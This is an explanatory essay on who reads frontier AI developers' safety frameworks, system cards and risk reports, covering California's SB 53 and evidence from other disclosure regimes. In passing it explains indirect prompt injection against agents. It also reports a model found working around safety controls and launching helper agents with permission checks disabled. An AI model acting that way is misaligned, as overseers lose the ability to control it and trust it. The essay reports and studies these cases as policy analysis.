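# Who reads and acts on frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

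## What developers publish and how readers could hold them to it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Many publish which dangerous abilities they test their models for, what the tests found, and what they will do if a model has one of those abilities. They began doing this voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since done something similar.

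California began requiring some of these disclosures in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California's law requires each developer to write its own rules, publish them and follow them, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The law's effect therefore depends a good deal on who reads the documents and whether they can act on what they find.

### Three kinds of document

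A safety framework is a standing document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if a model has them. METR, a research organisation, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development.

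OpenAI's framework contains one of the firmer commitments. The company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. An outsider can check whether OpenAI labelled a model High and whether it released the model, but OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards were sufficient. Some frameworks give readers even less to check. xAI's introduces thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it is hard to see how anyone could show that xAI had broken a commitment by not using them.

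A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI reported in the card for its deep research tool that its models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A reader who knew OpenAI's framework would recognise that wording as a description of the High threshold, and would know what to look for when the next model came out. Readers need both documents, because they can only test the promises in the framework against the facts in the card.

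A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given time, with supporting evidence. It can cover several models and must reach a conclusion, whereas a system card can just list results. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a chapter on these reports, with sections on timing, contents, redactions and external review. According to Anthropic's log of changes, a commitment added in April 2026 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. The trust doesn't have to use this power, so no commitment would be broken if it never requested a review.

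### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release on an earlier draft, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the aim was to "codify" what the leading companies had already agreed to do voluntarily.

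| What a large developer must produce | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material modification | The public |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | No later than the model's release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
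| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased models from theft, and handling of risks from models that it runs only internally. The transparency report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the transparency report, so the cards are now legal documents as well as technical ones. The statute does not require a risk report by name, so publishing such a full, argued assessment remains voluntary unless the developer's statutory framework promises one.

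"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The compulsory parts of these documents therefore contain little about other harms, such as discrimination or addictive design.

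Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The public never sees the documents in the last two rows of the table in their original form, because the California Legislature exempted both from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. The lack of public access matters most for models that a company uses in-house and has not released. The public can read how the developer generally approaches the risks from those models, but the assessment itself goes to a state office.

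Only California's Attorney General can sue, and penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The grounds include failing to publish, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The last ground makes a voluntary promise enforceable, at least where the promise is specific enough to break. A developer can still lawfully weaken a commitment by publishing the new version with a justification. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone is probably a weak deterrent. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk of reputational damage and lost business.

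A member of the public who spots a breach therefore has few formal options. The developer must give people a way to contact it, but the statute does not require it to answer. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. Employees who work on safety risks are better placed, because they can take concerns to the Attorney General and go to court if the company retaliates.

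From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois's law adds an independent audit, required from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

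### From publication to changed conduct

The best-known account of how disclosure is supposed to change a company's behaviour predates all of this. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies, from restaurant hygiene grades to corporate accounts, and described what they call an "action cycle". Users of the information act on it, the organisation that disclosed it notices, and the organisation responds. Put in terms of a frontier developer and its documents, the cycle runs like this:

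1. A reader obtains the document.
2. The reader understands it.
3. The reader changes a decision because of it.
4. The developer notices the changed decision.
5. The developer changes its conduct.

Disclosure can fail because of one broken link in the chain. Since 1983 American employers have had to give workers safety data sheets on the hazardous chemicals they handle. Workers can read the sheets, so the first link holds. The second link, understanding them, is weaker. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. The third, acting on them, mostly fails, because even a worker who understands the sheet perfectly may find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to buy a different chemical. The employer has complied fully with the law, but its workers behave as before, so it has no reason to change anything.

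The same thing could easily happen with a system card. Suppose a bank that buys access to a model reads the card closely and finds that the developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The bank's purchasing rules don't mention such tests, and the competing model is worse at the job, so the bank renews its contract. The developer sees the renewal but doesn't learn that the bank noticed the missing test.

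Disclosure can also change readers' decisions in ways that work against its purpose. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes policies that have effects from policies that are effective. Its example is nutrition labelling, which Congress introduced to reduce heart disease and other chronic illness. Shoppers who use the labels to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat have changed their behaviour without furthering that aim. Similarly, a customer might leave an AI developer that reported an alarming test result for one that never ran the test, which would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

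On their account, three conditions make the third link more likely to hold. The information has to serve the reader's own goals. It has to be available in a usable format when and where the reader decides, which is why a hygiene grade works better in a restaurant window than in a database. The reader also has to be able to understand it, which is a large question of its own for long technical documents. System cards look weak on the second condition for most readers, because the card is on the developer's website, while someone choosing software for a hospital is likely to be looking at a price list and a demonstration.

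The fourth link, which people tend to forget, also has conditions. A company notices a response only if it affects something the company cares about, such as profit or reputation, and managers can distinguish it from everything else. For example, if a customer decides not to buy because of the system card but doesn't say so, the developer may well conclude that its prices were too high.

SB 53 may not fit this model very well. The 2004 paper defines a transparency system as one that produces factual information "structured for comparability". California specified the topics a framework must address but left each developer to choose its own thresholds and format, so two companies can both comply and still be hard to compare. The state could still reduce these differences. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement the law, lists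 the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California still has to make.

Sources also disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about who the disclosures are for. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study on which SB 53 drew, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect transparency to inform the decisions of consumers, the public and future policymakers. *Trust but Verify* focuses mainly on future policymakers. It presents the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, while government bodies check what the companies claim. On that view, legislators are the most important readers, and disclosure could succeed by leading to a better law even if no developer changed anything in the meantime. The two aims are compatible, but a system card that no customer ever opens might still help legislators even though it would not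 inform consumers.

### Readers who decide and readers who pass judgements on

Some readers can respond to a risk report with a decision of their own. An investor can sell, an insurer can raise a premium or refuse cover, a customer can buy elsewhere, and an official can open an investigation. The third link is complete if one of them reads the report and acts on it.

Intermediaries, such as journalists, organisations that rate developers, and watchdog groups, read disclosures in order to inform others. Fung and colleagues argue that complex and contested information is often comprehensible only to sophisticated users, who then act as translators and advocates for everyone else. Few small investors read company accounts, for example, but Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) point out in *From Food to Finance* that brokers and analysts do, and that companies watch the result in their share price.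 System cards have no comparable measure of how readers respond.

An intermediary can also approach the company directly. American banks have to disclose their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood. Few mortgage applicants would have any use for those figures, but advocacy groups used them to compile public cases against particular banks and negotiate changes in lending with them. This may be the more plausible route for frontier AI, because few readers have both the technical knowledge to follow a system card and a contract they could cancel.

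In their 2004 paper, Fung and colleagues warn that intermediaries have interests of their own. They give the example of a local environmental group that might overstate a toxic threat to gain members. A reader who depends on someone else's summary of a risk report inherits any errors or distortions in that summary.

A few readers also get to see more than the public does. Anthropic redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, but gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that under Illinois's law, auditors will have access to unredacted versions of the documents developers publish. Auditors have to read these documents to do their job, unlike people who simply receive them by email.

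### Four grades of evidence

A document's availability is easily mistaken for evidence of its influence. Four grades of evidence help distinguish the two.

- Opened: someone opened the document. Download counts, page views or survey answers would show this. They would not show whether the person got past the first page.
- Understood: a reader understood the document well enough to find an error or a gap in it. A critique that identifies a missing evaluation meets this standard. A favourable summary doesn't, because anyone could write one from the press release.
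- Cited: someone cited the document in an action, such as a contract, an insurance exclusion, a lawsuit or a bill. The weakness here is that people also cite documents to support decisions they have already made.
- Changed: the developer changed something as a result. It corrected a card, ran an extra test or delayed a release. Timing alone is poor evidence for this, since developers revise their documents for many reasons. A statement from the developer is better, and so is a revision that matches a specific criticism.

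These do not always happen in order. A legislator can cite a system card she knows only from a newspaper, and a developer can correct an error that a single reader reported by email.

The lowest grade of evidence, such as readership figures, should be the easiest to get, but it is surprisingly scarce. SB 53 does not require developers to count their readers, and the nine elements that METR found to be common across safety frameworks do not include a readership figure. It is unclear whether any developer publishes one elsewhere.

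None of the four grades would capture the influence a document has when a developer changes its behavior because it expects scrutiny. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, apparently because managers guessed how people would react. A frontier developer might likewise run an additional test, or drop a claim it couldn't support, because it expected hostile readers who never came. A lack of evidence that anyone read a document is therefore weaker proof of failure than it looks, but it is no reason to credit the document with an influence that nobody has shown.

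## Who reads mandatory disclosures in other industries

Researchers have counted readers of software licences and company annual reports much more carefully than anyone has counted readers of system cards, and they have found low numbers. A few older disclosure rules have nevertheless changed how companies behave, apparently without many people studying the original documents.

### How many people open the documents

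In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Most software companies were not legally required to post their licences online, but courts generally hold buyers to the terms whether or not they have read them.

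In a 2009 version of the paper, Bakos and colleagues studied 66 companies using records from a panel of American households who had agreed to install software that logged every page they visited and how long they stayed. Anyone who spent at least one second on a licence page counted as a reader. The median stay was 29 seconds, while the average retail licence was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers weren't learning the terms second-hand either. In 148,552 visits, the researchers found three cases of a shopper looking at information about licences on a consumer review site.

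Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used similar browsing data and found that making the licence more prominent barely increases readership. It also found that people who did read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were. This is arguably a bigger problem for disclosure than low readership, because getting more people to open the document might not change what they do.

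Even companies' annual reports draw few requests in the days after filing, although investors have money at stake. American listed companies must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts it on EDGAR, a free public database. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) examined the database's server logs for 2003 to 2012. The average listed company's report drew 28.4 requests in total on the day of filing and the day after. Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018) also quotes the study as finding that the median company had nine requests on its filing day, and that the average had risen only to 28.9 after five days.

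These figures certainly miss some readers, because the SEC's logs don't record an investor who reads a filing on the company's own website or through a paid service such as Bloomberg. The researchers also had to remove automated downloads. They treated any internet address with 50 or more downloads in a day as a robot, according to the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log*, which documents their data. That rule could also exclude a bank whose analysts share an address. Ryans's *Using the EDGAR log file data set* compares three methods of counting human readers. But even if the filter wrongly removed half of the human requests, the true average would be only about 57, so a better filter probably wouldn't reveal a large readership. Counting people who read filings elsewhere might, but the logs can't show how many there are.

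### Pollution figures and restaurant grades

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best-known success. Since 1987 the United States has required many industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company the more pollution it reported, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Investors seem to have learned something new, though Hamilton's results don't show how many of them looked at the data themselves.

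Over the inventory's first eleven years, reported toxic releases fell by 43 percent. The EPA credited publication and the journalists and citizens' groups who analysed the figures. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and equipment that a plant installs to meet one rule may also cut its toxic releases. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* treats the inventory's role as an open question and examines it with plant-level data from oil refineries. The fall in share prices is therefore much firmer evidence of the inventory's effect than the fall in pollution is.

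There is better evidence that newspapers mattered as a channel. Campa (*Press and Leaks*, 2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. In her model, companies reduce emissions because they fear a story, so newspapers can have an effect even without publishing one. The evidence on households is mixed. Earlier studies found that households did not respond to the inventory, but Nicholas Sanders found that they revised their beliefs about local pollution when the government added more data.

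In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing the results of their health inspections. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat. They also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. They argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, which suggests that restaurants also improved their hygiene.

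The finding that restaurant grades reduced hospital admissions now looks doubtful. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Admissions then fell in neighbouring counties too, although those counties hadn't changed their grading. The separate findings on scores and customers still suggest that posted grades can influence both restaurants and diners.

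Some of the effect may also depend on disclosure being mandatory. Maricopa County, Arizona, made its restaurant grades voluntary in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade online. Among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove. Diners who saw no grade therefore couldn't easily tell whether a restaurant was clean.

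| Disclosure | What a reader can compare | Decision it could inform | Who passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Pages of legal terms | Whether to buy a product | Almost nobody |
| Annual report | Standard accounts and a long text | Whether to buy or sell shares | Analysts and data services |
| Toxics inventory | Quantity of each chemical released | Whether to invest, campaign or move house | Newspapers and citizens' groups |
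| Hygiene grade | One letter | Where to eat tonight | The county, which turns an inspection into a grade |

The licence is the weakest in every column. The two successes gave people a figure or a letter they could use without reading a long document, and in both cases somebody else had done some of the work. The annual report is harder to explain, because hardly anyone seems to open the original even though it has standard accounts, motivated readers and an industry of intermediaries.

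### What investors miss in annual reports

Much of an annual report repeats the previous year's, which makes the changes particularly informative. In *Lazy Prices*, the economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested whether investors notice these changes. They compared the wording of successive filings over two decades from 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018). They used fairly basic measures of similarity, including the document-comparison tool in a word processor.

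They then calculated the return from buying shares in companies whose wording had barely changed and betting against companies whose wording had changed a lot. Over the following year, this earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models would predict, or roughly 4 to 7 a year. The gains kept building for up to 18 months, which suggests that investors had not understood the changes when the reports came out. If they had, prices should have moved then. For changes in the section on risk factors, the extra return was 1.88 percentage points a month, or over 22 a year.

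These are returns on past data, and trading costs would reduce them, but they are still striking evidence about investors' attention. More than 86 percent of the changes had negative sentiment, so the market was slow to react to bad news that companies had disclosed publicly. When more investors downloaded the current and previous reports together, prices responded faster and later returns were smaller, so reading both seems to have helped investors notice the changes.

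Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements* that, from 2003 to 2016, the more often people had downloaded a company's filings beforehand, the less its earnings announcement surprised the market. Heavily read companies may differ in other ways, but this correlation fits the idea that a modest number of attentive readers can get information into a price that everyone else relies on.

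### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that findings like those on software licences are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they survey disclosure rules meant to help borrowers, patients and consumers, and conclude that the rules usually fail both to inform people and to improve their decisions. They blame legislators, who pass the mandates for political reasons; companies, which have little incentive to carry them out well; and recipients, who can't make much use of what they get. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

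One harm is that a disclosure rule can take the place of a rule that would work. In a 2015 essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider tell policymakers to identify which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and then assess what kind would help, which is harder than writing a longer disclosure form.

Critics mostly object to how broad this argument is. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two professors overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. The pollution inventory is a fair example, at least for its effect on investors and the press. Restaurant grades are also evidence against the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed", since the fix there was to replace an inspection report with a letter.

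Another reply is that most people will never read disclosures and don't need to. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this argument about contracts in 1979. Suppose a minority of buyers read the terms and walk away from bad ones. If the seller can't tell readers from non-readers, it has to offer everyone the same terms, and losing the readers may cost more than giving everyone decent terms. In that case, the non-readers get decent terms too.

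How large must the minority be? Bakos and colleagues worked this out for software, and a simplified version of their calculation is easy to follow. Take a program that sells for $100 and costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose good terms, such as a year of support, cost the seller $20 per sale, and that every reader refuses to buy without them. With good terms, the seller makes $80 from each buyer. With bad terms, it makes $100 from each non-reader and nothing from the readers. If *r* is the share of buyers who read, good terms pay when

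80 ≥ 100 × (1 − *r*), which means *r* ≥ 20%.

More generally, the share of readers must at least equal the cost of the good terms divided by the price. The actual share was about 0.1 percent, some 200 times too small. At that share, readers could protect only terms costing about ten cents on a $100 program. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might still behave well to protect their reputations, but the few readers in this market weren't making them do it.

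The argument is stronger for shares, because an investor who spots something can trade a large amount on it and profits from being early, whereas someone who reads a licence can only decline to buy one copy. The number of expert readers therefore matters less than what each of them can do. Even in the stock market, *Lazy Prices* suggests that it can take more than a year for share prices to fully reflect what companies disclose.

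### What carries over to AI safety documents

Customers of AI developers could, in principle, be a more effective minority than software shoppers, because their influence depends on their share of revenue. If a developer has $500 million in annual revenue and a safety test costs $500,000, the same simplified arithmetic suggests that customers worth 0.1 percent of revenue could make the test worthwhile if all of them would leave without it. In practice they would need to be worth somewhat more, since serving a model costs money. A safeguard that cost a tenth of revenue would need customers worth at least a tenth of revenue who would leave without it, which is much harder to imagine.

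A bigger problem with relying on customers is that the catastrophic risks in a safety framework fall mainly on people who may never have bought anything from the developer. Schwartz and Wilde's readers protect other customers because they all want roughly the same thing from the product. But a company choosing a model could reasonably decide that its purchasing department need not consider a small risk to the rest of the world.

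In that respect the pollution inventory is a closer match than the licence, because a factory's neighbours are often not its customers either. Newspapers and investors put pressure on the factory anyway. AI safety documents can have intermediaries like these, and a few good ones could matter more than thousands of customers skimming a system card. But the documents mostly lack a common measure like pounds of a chemical released, which made it easy for a reporter to rank local plants. Giving safety frameworks a single letter grade would require someone to do the job that health inspectors do for restaurants. The grade would also need to measure the right thing, since a developer could otherwise work towards a good grade without making its models any safer.

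Disclosures by restaurants and factories are also easier to check. Diners get sick, neighbours smell smoke, and an inspector can return the next year to see whether things have improved. Readers have much less evidence for checking an AI developer's assessment that the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is low.

The method in *Lazy Prices*, comparing successive versions of a company's reports, should work well for safety frameworks. Developers reissue them with edits, and a reader can compare two versions in minutes with ordinary software. But the incentive to do so is weaker. An investor who notices a new risk in an annual report can bet against the shares, while a watchdog group that notices a weaker safety commitment can get press coverage at most.

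Companies may also start writing for software instead of people. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that companies expecting more machine downloads of their filings made the filings easier for machines to process and avoided words that algorithms treat as negative. If customers come to rely on automated summaries of system cards, AI developers will have a similar reason to choose wording that suits the software.

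## How length and technical detail affect outside scrutiny

An average system card takes about two hours to read, and much longer to study. That puts most people off, but length is probably the easiest obstacle to get around, because one patient reader can find an important passage and show it to everyone else. It is harder to make up for a lack of expertise, or to compare developers that run different tests. And if a developer has withheld the evidence for a claim, outsiders can't check the claim.

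### How long the documents are

The most useful count is in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems. It counts about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, and puts the average system card at about 30,700 words. The 22 documents together average only about 21,600 words, so the higher average must leave out some shorter documents, presumably those that developers call model cards. It can cover at most 15 of the 22, since 16 cards averaging 30,700 words would exceed the total.

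The average system card takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the whole collection takes 32 hours. That is roughly the speed used to estimate that a software licence takes eight to ten minutes to read, but few people can absorb technical material that fast. At 100 words a minute, which leaves time to study tables and look up terms, one card takes five hours and the collection takes 79 hours, or about two working weeks.

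Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards* website. That is shorter than Anthropic's average.

| Card | Length | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 317 pages | Anthropic's own page numbers |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 212 pages | Anthropic's own page numbers |
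| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 77 pages | Online posts, July 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 28,000 words, on a web page without page numbers | Free Systems |
| Google, Gemini 3 | 26 pages | Online posts, July 2026 |

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions (2026), which writes for software testers. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 120 pages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *System Card* that this was nearly three times the length of the previous card.

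The cards also come out often. Anthropic published at least six between June and November 2026, for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Some are hard to understand on their own. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic bases its judgement of the risk partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. To check that reasoning, a reader has to go back to Fable 5's 317-page card.

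Few readers need every page of a safety disclosure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 opens with a four-page summary, and its main section on catastrophic risk takes up 31 pages. Another 67 pages cover the model's general capabilities and welfare, meaning whether it might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Someone who only wants to know about catastrophic risk could start with the summary and the main risk section, which make up 35 of the 212 pages, and turn to the sections on cyberattacks and alignment if something looked wrong.

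### Short documents and missing ones

Readers found a controversial passage in the longest of these cards almost immediately. On 10 June 2026, Willison (2026) linked to a post by Jonathon Ready about a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic had explained in the card that it added new interventions because recent models could accelerate their own development. Ready objected that if Fable stopped helping you, you would never know. Later that month, Anthropic recorded in the card's change log that the safeguard now switched to one of its Opus models instead and was no longer different in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards. The revision closely fits the criticism, but that doesn't prove the critics caused it.

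One discovery can't show how many other passages went unnoticed. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes book-length reviews of system cards, said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that with a 319-page card he had to skip various things.

But if Anthropic had published a 26-page card, it might not have mentioned the safeguard, and Ready would have had nothing to find. Campsie and colleagues write that xAI's Grok models had no extensive model card until Grok 4.6, in August 2026. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes xAI's earlier documentation for Grok 4.1 as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks and training data. Critics could complain that this was thin, but they couldn't dispute test results that xAI hadn't published.

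Shortening a card can also remove evidence. The card for Fable 5.1 is a third shorter than the one for Fable 5. The contents list for Fable 5 has four sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, while the list for Fable 5.1 has none. Anthropic may have reported such tests under other headings, or there may have been fewer of them.

Missing information currently seems to obstruct scrutiny more than excess information does. This could change as disclosure becomes compulsory. A developer can leave something it wants to keep quiet out of a voluntary document, but if the law requires the information, one of the few ways left to obscure it is to bury it in a long document.

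### The expertise a reader needs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a result that means more to a specialist than to other readers. It covers indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. The share of these attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent.

To most people this looks like a very good score becoming slightly better. A specialist would look at the failures, which fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, or by a factor of about 18. That is a big improvement, but at that rate roughly two in every 1,000 attempts would still succeed, which matters for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day. The specialist would also notice that OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model and to test it, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might work more often. (OpenAI also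 worked with an outside company, Gray Swan, on separate tests.)

OpenAI could explain all this in the card, but doing so for every result would make the card much longer. Writing for lay readers therefore partly conflicts with keeping cards short.

Plain words can be just as hard to interpret. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Any reader can see that the company became more worried, but the words don't give a probability. One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100, while another might take it to mean 1 in 10,000.

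### Tests that don't line up

Readers will have trouble telling which developer's model misbehaves less. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic monitored the internal use of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It found the model working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because OpenAI's compares two of its own models, while Anthropic's is a rate in real use, based on a different definition of misbehaviour.

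Shared tests don't always help readers compare models. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often report the same benchmark with different tools, different subsets of the tasks, or different amounts of reasoning time. Many familiar benchmarks have also become so easy that scores bunch near the top.

Scores may not be comparable even within one company. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. These changes are reasonable, but they make it harder for outsiders to follow trends across several models.

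*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a commenter who called the lack of a standard reporting framework "one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability". Mamirov and colleagues later examined five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

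### What developers and evaluators leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and by outside evaluators. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of context that readers need to interpret the results, and the average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on describing what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on the access and resources the evaluators had (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them.

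| What the report tells the reader | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing power or time | 7 |
| How the public can send corrections | 5 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the report before publication | 4 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| What would make the findings out of date | 0 |

The most important of these gaps is probably the lack of information about evaluators' access to the model. An evaluator's failure to get dangerous biological advice out of a model is fairly reassuring if the team had three months and a version with the safeguards switched off, but much less so if it had three days with the public version. In 13 of the 20 reports, readers couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

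Reports by outside evaluators scored only slightly higher than those by developers. Averaging the published scores gives about 1.0 for the seven outside reports and 0.8 for the thirteen by developers. The scores measure how thoroughly a report describes the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a report could get full marks for stating and explaining that nobody had reviewed it. The sample also predates the much longer cards of 2026, which may describe evaluations more thoroughly.

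Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, two of whom said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. The study concludes that auditors currently use the reports more than policymakers do. This is thin evidence about readership, but there is little other evidence.

Developers omit some details deliberately. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains redactions, and its analysis of misalignment refers to one of the main systems only as "Model 2", presumably because Anthropic hadn't released it. Outsiders can't try an unreleased model. Developers often have good reasons to redact, since nobody would benefit from a public account of exactly which weapons questions a model answers well. But outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

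### One finding and three readers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company has not measured a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development work. The claim matters because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could arrive before developers have safeguards ready.

A lay reader can conclude that Anthropic doesn't think AI has doubled the speed of its work, but can't tell whether a doubling would be alarming or how close the company is to one.

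A specialist would pay attention to the qualifiers. A doubling that lasted a month would not be "sustained", and one that came partly from hiring more engineers would not be fully "AI-attributable". The specialist could also look for other estimates. In November, METR, which has had more access to Anthropic than the public has, estimated that AI was accelerating research there by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz (2026) cites that figure in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to dispute Anthropic's similar judgement about its next model. At 1.9 times the normal speed, a year's progress takes 6.3 months, compared with six months at twice the speed. The specialist can therefore conclude that the finding may be close to the threshold and depends heavily on how the speedup is measured, but can't show that it is wrong.

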